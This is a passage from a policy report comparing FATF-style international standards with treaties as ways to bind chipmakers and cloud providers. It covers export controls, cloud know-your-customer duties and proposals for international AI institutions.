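- the 1999 convention against terrorist financing;
- the 2000 convention against organised crime;
- the 2003 convention against corruption.

FATF assessors rate countries on this as they do on the other Recommendations. A government that has not ratified one of the four treaties is not bound by it, but may get a worse rating. Recommendation 3 also asks countries to base their definition of the crime of money laundering on the drug and organised crime conventions, so the FATF did not have to write its own.

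Article 7 of the organised crime convention in turn obliges its parties to regulate banks, with an emphasis on customer identification, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. It also calls on them to use international organisations' work against money laundering as a guideline, and the negotiators recorded that they had the FATF's forty Recommendations particularly in mind. The FATF thus fills in the details of a general treaty duty and can revise them without reopening the treaty.

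The convention has few ways of its own to make a state carry out Article 7. Its parties did not agree on a system of reviews until 2018, when the FATF had already been evaluating its members' banking rules for more than 25 years.

### Splitting a draft treaty into recommendations

Yeh (2022), in *New Financial Action Task Force Recommendations to Fight Corruption and Money Laundering*, proposes that the FATF adopt as recommendations a set of rules that have little chance of becoming a treaty. The rules come from a draft protocol to the UN convention against corruption. Its central provision would require the real sender and the real recipient of any transfer above 3,000 dollars to certify digitally that they own the money. A front man moving someone else's money would have to make a false certification, and prosecutors could charge him for it without first proving where the money came from.

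Yeh sees little interest in the United Nations in another anti-corruption treaty. Members would have to agree on one detailed text and then ratify it. Yeh therefore proposes splitting the draft treaty into 19 FATF recommendations, which each country could adapt to its own law and adopt when it was ready. More than 200 jurisdictions have already committed to the FATF's standards. If the 38 OECD members adopted the new recommendations first, they would show that the rules work, and a treaty might follow.

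UN treaties have adopted a FATF recommendation before. The FATF recommended customer identification in 1990, and the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption included it in 2000 and 2003. The spread of the crypto travel rule is also evidence that a recommendation can spread quickly. The certification rule would be well suited to the same approach, since banks already have to send names with wire transfers.

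The proposal is less convincing about consensus. Individual countries would not need to agree on when to adopt the rules, but the FATF's plenary would first have to agree by consensus to recommend them. The plenary is much smaller than the UN, which makes consensus easier, but it still includes China, India and the United States.

Splitting the text also does not make it much shorter. Several of the 19 recommendations tell countries to implement a particular article of the draft, and one covers 23 articles and an annexed guarantee. Assessors could not rate a country on these without the detailed language that Yeh hopes to leave to national parliaments. If every parliament may change that language, a launderer can also send money through a country with a weaker version. Yeh accepts that adoption would be uneven and that countries might pick only the recommendations they like. Uneven adoption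 is a bigger problem for a rule that needs information from both ends of a payment than for one that each country can apply by itself.

Much of the package also has little to do with the FATF's work. It includes public funding for election candidates, triple damages in lawsuits over corruption, rules on how multinational companies set internal prices, and special courts whose judges a UN commission would vet. Finance ministries, which send many of the delegates to the FATF, do not usually control their countries' election laws.

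Other parts of Yeh's proposal need an international institution, which a recommendation cannot create. One part calls for UN-funded inspectors with legal immunity and strong powers to investigate corruption. Yeh models them on the UN-backed commission in Guatemala, whose work led to 1,540 indictments. A treaty between Guatemala and the United Nations created that commission, which closed in 2019 after the president refused to renew its mandate. Yeh would make the new inspectors' mandate permanent. But a permanent mandate in a non-binding text would not have stopped Guatemala's president from ending the commission's work, and even one in a treaty might not have.

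Yeh still considers the treaty ideal, partly on the grounds that treaty obligations override domestic law and would impose the reforms quickly. This holds in some legal systems, but only for provisions that courts can apply directly. In Britain, Parliament would first have to pass a statute, and many countries require a statute to create a new crime. The treaty would therefore lose much of its supposed advantage in speed, and the proposal would make most sense for a few rules that banks can apply and ministries can supervise.

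### Treaty and standard compared

Turner gives three reasons why soft law is preferred in finance: regulators have to respond quickly to crises, legislatures in powerful countries are unwilling to give up control, and politicians may alter a technical compromise before agreeing to ratify it. Turner also argues that the choice between treaty and soft law matters little, because either can achieve its aims. The origin of a statute may make no difference to a firm that has to follow it. But Turner's main examples are the FATF and the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, and neither involves foreign inspectors who need a right to enter private premises, which states have usually wanted a treaty before granting.

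| | Treaty | FATF standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that ratify; firms usually through national law | No state in law; firms through national law |
| Time to adopt | From signature to entry into force, 14 months for the OECD convention and over four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention; the AI convention was still waiting after two years | Eight months from the decision on crypto firms to the detailed note |
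| Ease of amendment | Usually needs new ratifications; technical lists can be easier | Consensus of the plenary, without ratification |
| Monitoring | Depends on the treaty: plant inspections for chemicals, peer review for bribery | Peer review with published ratings |
| Consequence of breach | Legal responsibility to other parties; possible loss of rights under the treaty | Poor ratings, possible listing and extra checks by foreign banks |
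| Exit | Formal notice, 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year for the OECD convention | No legal obligation to end, but a country outside the FATF can still be listed |

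## Laws that already bind chipmakers and cloud providers in several countries

A Dutch company needs a government licence to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and an American company needs one to sell its best AI chips there. No treaty on AI requires these licences. The Dutch requirement comes from a non-binding international list that governments copied into their own law, much as banking laws come from the FATF Recommendations. The United States also applies some of its rules directly to factories in other countries, whether or not those countries pass a law.

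### From the Wassenaar list to an export licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) should need an export licence. According to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members.

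Like the FATF, Wassenaar works by consensus and has no founding treaty. Members should base their national controls on its lists, but each government decides which sales to allow, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. If the Netherlands refuses a licence, Japan may still let a Japanese company make the same sale. Wassenaar has nothing like the FATF's published evaluations or its grey list.

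Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, show how an entry on the list comes to bind a firm. Under entry 3.B.1.f of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), a machine is controlled if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list gives a formula for the second test:

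smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they easily meet the first test. ASML's best older machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the 2022 list did not cover these older machines. Chipmakers can still use them to make quite advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.

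The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) shows that the EU entry, 3B001.f, has almost the same number as the Wassenaar entry and the same wording. The same is true of the US entry in *Annex A ECCN categories*, a copy of the US list from the distributor Westcon-Comstor that may be out of date. Britain's statutory list marks each entry that comes from Wassenaar with a W.

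In the EU, a Wassenaar control-list entry binds exporters through a 2021 regulation, which requires a licence to export anything listed in its first annex. The Commission updates the annex, and an update takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. ASML therefore gets a new legal duty without a vote in the Dutch parliament. Exporters in Cyprus get the same duty, although Cyprus is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

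In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, amends the list by regulation. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* appeared in August 2017, eight months after the plenary. An American exporter who deliberately ignores the list can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### How governments worked around Russia's veto

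Any of Wassenaar's 42 members can block a change to its list. Russia has vetoed new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The other members cannot expel Russia because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even without a veto, adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years.

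Wassenaar still makes less contentious changes to its control lists. In December 2025 the plenary announced updates to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, but it did not mention chips.

Governments that wanted controls on chips began to adopt them separately. In September 2023 the Netherlands introduced a national licence requirement for ASML's newer 193-nanometre machines. A Latvian government document lists a lithography entry of this kind under Wassenaar's numbering. The entry adds a test of how precisely a machine can align one layer of a chip with another, with a limit of 1.50 nanometres. In October 2023 the United States lowered the constant in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25, which reduces the result for the same machine from 50 to about 36 nanometres.

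During 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and Norway were among the countries that added their own controls on semiconductors, quantum computers or other new technologies. In September the United States began letting exporters send certain listed items to countries with equivalent controls without an individual American licence. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. Governments could therefore gain easier trade by adopting equivalent controls, whereas the FATF relies mostly on the threat of worse trade for countries that don't adopt its standards.

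Because goods move freely between EU member states, an exporter could avoid one country's control list by sending a machine to a member state that didn't control it and shipping it abroad from there. The national lists also differ in language, legal form and coverage, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. As a partial remedy under EU law, the Commission publishes the national lists together, and one member state may then require a licence for an item on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

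In 2025 the EU found a more complete solution. The Commission may update the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted in groups such as Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" on additional items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then required a licence for these items throughout the EU from 15 November.

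Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, although a lawyer could argue that a promise Wassenaar itself never adopted is not the kind of commitment the 2021 regulation was meant to cover. The Commission used the method again in 2026. The new list, in force since 20 November, adds equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and more integrated circuits, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the software company AEB.

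One of the 2025 additions covers AI chips with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, which is widely used to train AI models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800.

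States that agree can therefore copy a non-binding text into binding law even when the organisation behind it is deadlocked. The resulting controls cover fewer countries, because members such as India, Türkiye and South Africa have not joined them as a group. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls.

### An American licence for a chip made in Taiwan

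American export law also covers some goods that no American company made or shipped. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can need a US licence if its maker used certain American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment was produced with such technology. The rule dates from 1959, but the United States used it much more after 2020, first to cut off supplies to the Chinese company Huawei and then, from October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China.

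Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a score of 8,000 and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. Three facts together create the need for an American licence:

1. The chip is powerful enough. The US entry, 3A090, covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones that pack a lot of performance into a small area.
2. The factory uses American tools. It etches and inspects the wafers with machines from companies such as Applied Materials and KLA, which developed them with listed American technology. Dutch and Japanese machines elsewhere on the production line make no difference.
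3. The customer has its headquarters in China. The rule would apply even if the factory sent the chips to the customer's data centre in Malaysia.

The factory must therefore apply for a US licence to send a Taiwanese product to a Chinese customer, and it would probably not get one. Since January 2026, however, the Commerce Department has considered case by case sales to China of some chips already on the American market, such as Nvidia's H200. This rule would not require a licence if the customer were a German company with no Chinese parent.

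The American threshold is lower than the one in the EU's 2025 list, so an exporter has to check both. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores about 5,000, which meets the American threshold but not the European one.

American officials can cut off a factory in Taiwan from things it needs, even though they have no power to search it. A modern chip factory depends on American machines, spare parts, software and engineers, and many of its largest customers are American. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban only after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

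The department can also impose fines under the rule itself. Seagate, which makes hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after its two competitors had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million fine for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives, which it had made abroad with equipment covered by the rule. Seagate runs its business from California, so the department could enforce the rule against it more easily than against a purely foreign company.

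The rule can lead to something close to customer due diligence. In October 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC learned that a chip it had made for another customer had turned up in a Huawei product. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department responded by presuming that the most advanced types of logic chip need a licence. A factory can overcome the presumption if, for instance, an approved designer or packaging company vouches for the chip. Factories, including those in Taiwan, also have to collect and report information about some of their customers.

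This works because American tools are hard to replace. Foreign banks pay attention to American sanctions because access to dollars is also hard to replace. If Chinese companies learn to build the machines they now lack, a factory that uses only Chinese machines will fall outside the rule.

### Objections from allies and China

Allied governments object that the United States decides which customers their companies may serve, although their parliaments never agreed to it. They resisted successfully in 1982, when President Reagan applied American export rules to European companies that were using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and other governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

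The recent disputes have been quieter. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that after the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan worried about broken contracts, Chinese retaliation and the loss of trade secrets. Both countries eventually adopted their own controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines that the United States had been trying to control. That December the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others, from a new version of the rule for chipmaking equipment.

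The extraterritorial rule can therefore work like a threat of grey-listing. A government can keep control over its own exporters by passing an equivalent law; otherwise, the United States may regulate them instead. SIPRI reports that a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would seek to extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to partner countries' exports. Some American observers doubt this could succeed unless the United States returns to serious negotiations. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

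China objects to the purpose of the rules as well as their reach. The American controls were designed largely to hold back Chinese chips and AI, whereas Wassenaar's do not single out a country. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American controls in December 2022. Under rules it adopted in 2021, it can forbid companies in China to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, so a company with business in both countries may have to choose which country to disobey.

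China has also copied the method. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, or if their makers had used certain Chinese technology. The following month it suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce. SIPRI warns that export controls will lose their legitimacy if governments use them to bargain. Legitimacy would also matter for any future duty on computing providers, because governments would have to trust that it served a common purpose and did not simply protect the strongest supplier.

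### Customer checks for cloud companies

A licence for a chip does not control who uses the chip over the internet. In December 2023, Heim and Egan told the Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips they were forbidden to buy. The department had long held that renting out computing power is not exporting the computer.

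Heim and Egan argued against a complete ban, because customers might move to cloud companies in less regulated countries. A chip seller loses control of a chip once it is abroad, but a cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing and can end the service at any time. Heim and Egan wanted the department to use these advantages by having cloud companies identify customers who used very large amounts of computing power and refuse those on an American blacklist.

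In January 2024 the department proposed a rule along similar lines, which borrowed heavily from banking. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to:

- identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses;
- report when a foreign customer planned to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks, with the expected computing power, the dates and the customer's security practices;
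- close or refuse accounts if the government ordered it.

Such a rule would have reached much of the world through a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. The rule's legal basis was a 1977 law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign transactions, and two presidential orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American servers. President Biden issued the second in October 2023, which added the requirement to report on AI training.

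Other governments had reasons for concern. A French company that trained a model on an American cloud might have had to reveal its plans to a foreign government. A group of French experts told President Macron that the proposal could "reinforce American dominance" in AI.

The department aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on training. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still require customer identification, but the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats Biden's order as a precedent for customer checks by cloud companies, but the precedent is weak because the order only told the department to propose them.

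In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much larger plan, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which lasted four months. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import.

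Cloud companies could have avoided much of the licensing by accepting conditions. An approved American company, for example, would have had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and place no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. The framework would thus have let the United States use its own licences to set rules for data centres in more than a hundred countries without their governments' consent.

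Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rules would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

On the same day, the department reminded exporters of a narrower duty. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows the provider will use them to train AI models for certain Chinese customers, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American cloud company may also need a licence if it knowingly helps with such work, and it must obey financial sanctions like any other company. At the end of 2026, American chipmakers work under detailed licensing rules, while cloud companies seem to have no general duty to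 find out who is training a model on their machines. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

### What national law can already require

A government that accepted an international duty for chipmakers could often impose it without a new statute. Most of the important chipmaking countries have export controls, partly because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires them, and their laws let ministers or officials add items and conditions by regulation. The existing laws for cloud companies vary much more from country to country.

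| Jurisdiction | Law that could carry a duty for chips and chipmaking equipment | Main rules for cloud and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Emergency powers and the 2021 order could support customer identification |
| European Union | Dual-use regulation of 2021 | AI Act for developers; a cybersecurity directive for cloud companies |
| Netherlands | EU regulation, plus national rules on chipmaking equipment | EU rules |
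| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which has covered 23 more types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | AI law of 2025, without penalties |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act; permits required for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since June 2025 | AI law that mainly directs the government |
| China | Export Control Law of 2020 and dual-use regulations of 2024 | Many internet services must verify users' real identities |

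Taiwan is a useful case because it copies a standard written by a group it doesn't belong to, as most countries that follow the FATF do. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a duty that left out Taiwan would not bind the most important manufacturers.

The export laws can all require a chipmaker to check a buyer abroad, but they give a government little power over sales to customers at home. The American emergency law has the same limit because it concerns foreign interests. Most of these countries would need another legal basis to require every large data centre to identify all its customers. China comes closest to having one, although its identity rules serve domestic surveillance and censorship as well as security.

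The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not require the cloud company that rents out the chips to check who is training such a model. The EU's cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents, but it does not require that check either.

Within the United States, the government has so far relied mostly on promises from companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They include Nvidia and Google, but not Amazon or Microsoft, the other two large American cloud companies.

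Three major proposals in Congress would set binding rules for the most advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.

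## A standard or a treaty for chipmakers and cloud providers

No treaty or international standard yet requires cloud companies to find out who is training a powerful AI model on their machines. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed creating such duties through an organisation that sets standards and rates countries, as the FATF does. Others have proposed a treaty, usually modelled on the agreements about nuclear or chemical weapons.

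### Proposals for an AI standard-setter

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) name the FATF as one model for an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. They consider the FATF's evaluations more intrusive than letting countries report on themselves, but less intrusive than inspecting data centres. They expect standards to have trouble keeping up with the technology, because governments agree on them slowly and a leading AI model can be out of date within a year. Governments would also need a reason to take part, so Ho and colleagues suggest reserving some AI technology or computing resources for countries that do.

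*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A certified country would have to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps also exports of specialised chips to them. The scheme would exclude military AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start it and that their trade rules would then give others a reason to join. This is harsher than a grey listing, because an uncertified country would lose trade from the first day, whereas the FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries.

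In October 2023 the G7, which created the FATF, published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima process. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar argues that this process could spread as FATF standards did, with regional bodies and national AI safety institutes doing the expert work. Shankar admits that the FATF's grey list has no ready equivalent for AI. Governments might limit access to advanced AI or cloud services in risky countries, but the G7 would first have to agree on AI policy and data protection.

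Since then, governments have built parts of such a system. Several countries set up AI safety institutes and linked them in a network, and in 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' own reports on how they follow the G7 code. But nobody rates countries' AI laws as the FATF rates their banking laws, and no country loses trade for lacking AI laws.

### Proposals for a treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules, an agency to monitor them and an agreement on chips. The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI rules. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners said they were.

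*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers would have to submit to audits of these models and of their own security and management. If a network of national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, it could order a developer to pause.

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each country would have to move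 every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that could make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

These proposals differ partly because some goals allow for more failures than others. Governments can accept a system that misses some money laundering, and the FATF's misses a good deal. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal, so for them a published bad rating would come far too late. A government that mainly wants to know who is training large models can accept more gaps and may prefer whichever option can start sooner.

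### A duty to identify and report large customers

The two routes are easier to compare if both are applied to one modest duty, which is that cloud companies must identify and report to the government any customer that rents more than a set amount of computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a version for the United States that borrows from banking. Companies would keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly revise the threshold with the industry.

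Suppose the set amount is 10²⁵ operations in a year. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A customer would reach the set amount after about 2.8 million chip-hours, such as by renting 4,000 chips for a month. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers. Training rarely uses more than about half of a chip's top speed, so this method overstates how many operations the customer ran, but the company can apply it without looking at the customer's data or code.

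A bill does not show whether the customer trained a new model or ran an existing one for millions of users. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Since there would not be many very large customers, a government could simply collect reports on all of them and ask them what they are doing.

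Customers could also split their work among several cloud providers, much as launderers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. To catch this, each provider would have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, and a government office would have to add up each owner's use across providers. This would be hard in a country where companies don't have to disclose their owners.

The largest AI developers own data centres, so they may not rent computing power. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could eventually cover a company's use of its own machines. Chipmakers could have a matching duty to report anyone who buys more than a set number of advanced chips, so the government would know where the large private data centres are likely to be.

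### The same duty by two routes

| | Standard | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Officials from trade, technology and security ministries, with engineers from AI safety institutes | Diplomats, with advice from the same officials and engineers |
| Who adopts it | An assembly of member governments, by consensus | Each state, by signing and ratifying |
| Statute needed | A law that requires cloud companies to identify and report large customers | The same law |
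| Who supervises the companies | A national authority, such as the US Commerce Department | The same authority, plus international inspectors if the treaty gives them access |
| Who checks the countries | Experts from other member countries | A treaty organisation or the other parties |
| What a refusing country loses | Its good rating, then easy access to chips and cloud services if other governments act on the listing | Rights under the treaty if it has joined; if it has not, any trade that the treaty forbids |

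Either text would normally reach a cloud company only through a national statute, and that statute could be the same word for word.

FATF rules require a duty to report customers to the state to have a basis in statute. A similar duty on cloud providers would need one too, because cloud contracts are also confidential. In the United States, the emergency order of 2021 could support checks on foreign customers, but Congress would probably need to pass a law to cover American ones. The European Union could amend its AI Act or adopt a new regulation, which would bind companies in all 27 member states at once. Under either a standard or a treaty, a government that already has the necessary powers could act within months.

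Past cases give a rough idea of how long each route would take. The FATF took eight months to produce its detailed crypto rules, and the travel rule then took between seven months and five and a half years to reach firms in Singapore, Britain and the EU. Negotiators spent about two years on the Council of Europe's AI convention and more than ten on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bribery convention took about one year to come into force, and the chemical convention took about four. Britain's law for chemical companies came a year before the chemical convention took effect, and the United States' law came almost three years after.

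The following ranges are estimates based on those few cases, and a new organisation could easily fall outside them:

| Stage | Standard (estimate) | Treaty (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the text | 1–2 years | 2–10 years |
| Wait for it to take effect | None | 1–4 years |
| Pass laws in the main computing countries | 1–6 years | 0–3 years |
| Total | 2–8 years | 3–17 years |

A standard would save time mainly before the text reaches a parliament. After that, it may even be slower than a treaty, because governments can prepare their laws while they wait for a treaty to take effect. Either route is slow for an industry that releases better models every few months.

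### What would replace access to banks

The FATF's threat works partly because banks carry it out for fear of fines. A cloud company has no comparable reason to avoid paying customers from a country with weak AI laws.

Governments could create that reason by law. An AI standard could include an equivalent of Recommendation 19 that made cloud companies check customers from black-listed countries more closely. Officials who license chip exports could also take a country's rating into account. Companies would then pass the pressure on, as banks do, but only in countries that had adopted the rule. The FATF has had more than thirty years to persuade almost every country to adopt its rules.

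The possible penalties also work at different speeds:

- Chips already in a data centre keep working after a listing. The country suffers later, when it cannot buy the next generation.
- A cloud company can close an account at once, as a bank can.
- The developer of an AI model can also cut off foreign users quickly.

The last of these happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The case shows that such a penalty can work quickly but can also affect people it was not meant to punish. A country that has seen this may build its own models and data centres to protect itself, which would weaken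 the threat of future penalties.

The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would put pressure on countries that sell AI as well as those that buy chips. It is hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer can't see whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a car, and most products may soon involve AI somewhere. The ban would be more practical for AI services sold directly to customers. Ho and colleagues compare it to the way states close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. A regulator could likewise refuse to let a chatbot company from an uncertified country do business.

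### A few suppliers and many buyers

Almost every country has banks and needs foreign ones, but computing is much more concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each of the civilian goods covered by nuclear export controls. This concentration makes the threat of being cut off very strong against countries that only buy chips, but weak against the few that sell them, because an organisation cannot easily punish a country when the punishment depends on that country's products.

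This could lead to a standard that binds buyers but exempts sellers. Buyers would have good reason to call it a cartel and to suspect that a rule about dangerous AI was meant to protect American cloud companies. The FATF has faced a similar complaint about its rich founding members, but those members all had banks of their own to regulate.

The best reply is that the suppliers depend on one another. Factories in Taiwan need Dutch lithography machines and American tools, and American chip designers need those factories, so no supplier could ignore the others for long. An organisation would also need to persuade far fewer governments than the FATF did. If the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan passed the same law, it would cover most of the companies that make advanced chips outside China, as well as the three American companies that dominate cloud computing.

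Supplier countries could also offer rewards. The United States already waives some export licences for countries with equivalent controls, and could also waive them for countries that make their cloud companies identify large customers. A finance ministry that would resent a grey-listing might welcome getting chips faster. But these rewards become less valuable as other suppliers appear. A customer in the Gulf that can buy good Chinese chips will not give up much for easier access to American ones.

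### Pressure on the United States and China

Peer pressure has not worked well on the United States, which still has gaps in its rules on lawyers and company ownership. An AI organisation would have even less influence, because its main threat would depend on American chips.

China has faced American chip controls since 2022, so a listing could take away only what it can still buy. It also has its own supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's Ascend chips. It has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies would still gain from foreign chips, but other countries cannot stop China from building AI by refusing to sell it chips.

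But the United States and China might not need much pressure to accept a duty this modest. The US Commerce Department proposed something very similar in 2024, and China already requires many internet services to verify their users' identities. Both countries are FATF members, so their officials are used to foreign experts reviewing how they supervise private companies. The American proposal never became a final rule, but more because of a change of president than because of any objection in principle to identifying customers.

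The reply is much weaker for a duty that would slow either country down. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both. Even if they are right, each government would want proof that the other was complying. An FATF-style review can show that a country has a law and that its inspectors use it, but it is not designed to find a data centre that the government has hidden.

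How much China's agreement matters depends on the goal. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and regards a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, sets out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. An American law alone could identify a large share of the world's biggest cloud customers, but it could not give the United States enough time for that slower development.

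In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their published descriptions, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". By November they also planned to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

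None of this puts a duty on companies, but shared testing methods could become the first part of a common standard. The FATF's members also began by comparing the rules they already had. The wider trend is less encouraging. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China moving apart on AI diplomacy that same year.

### Ratification and the countries that stay out

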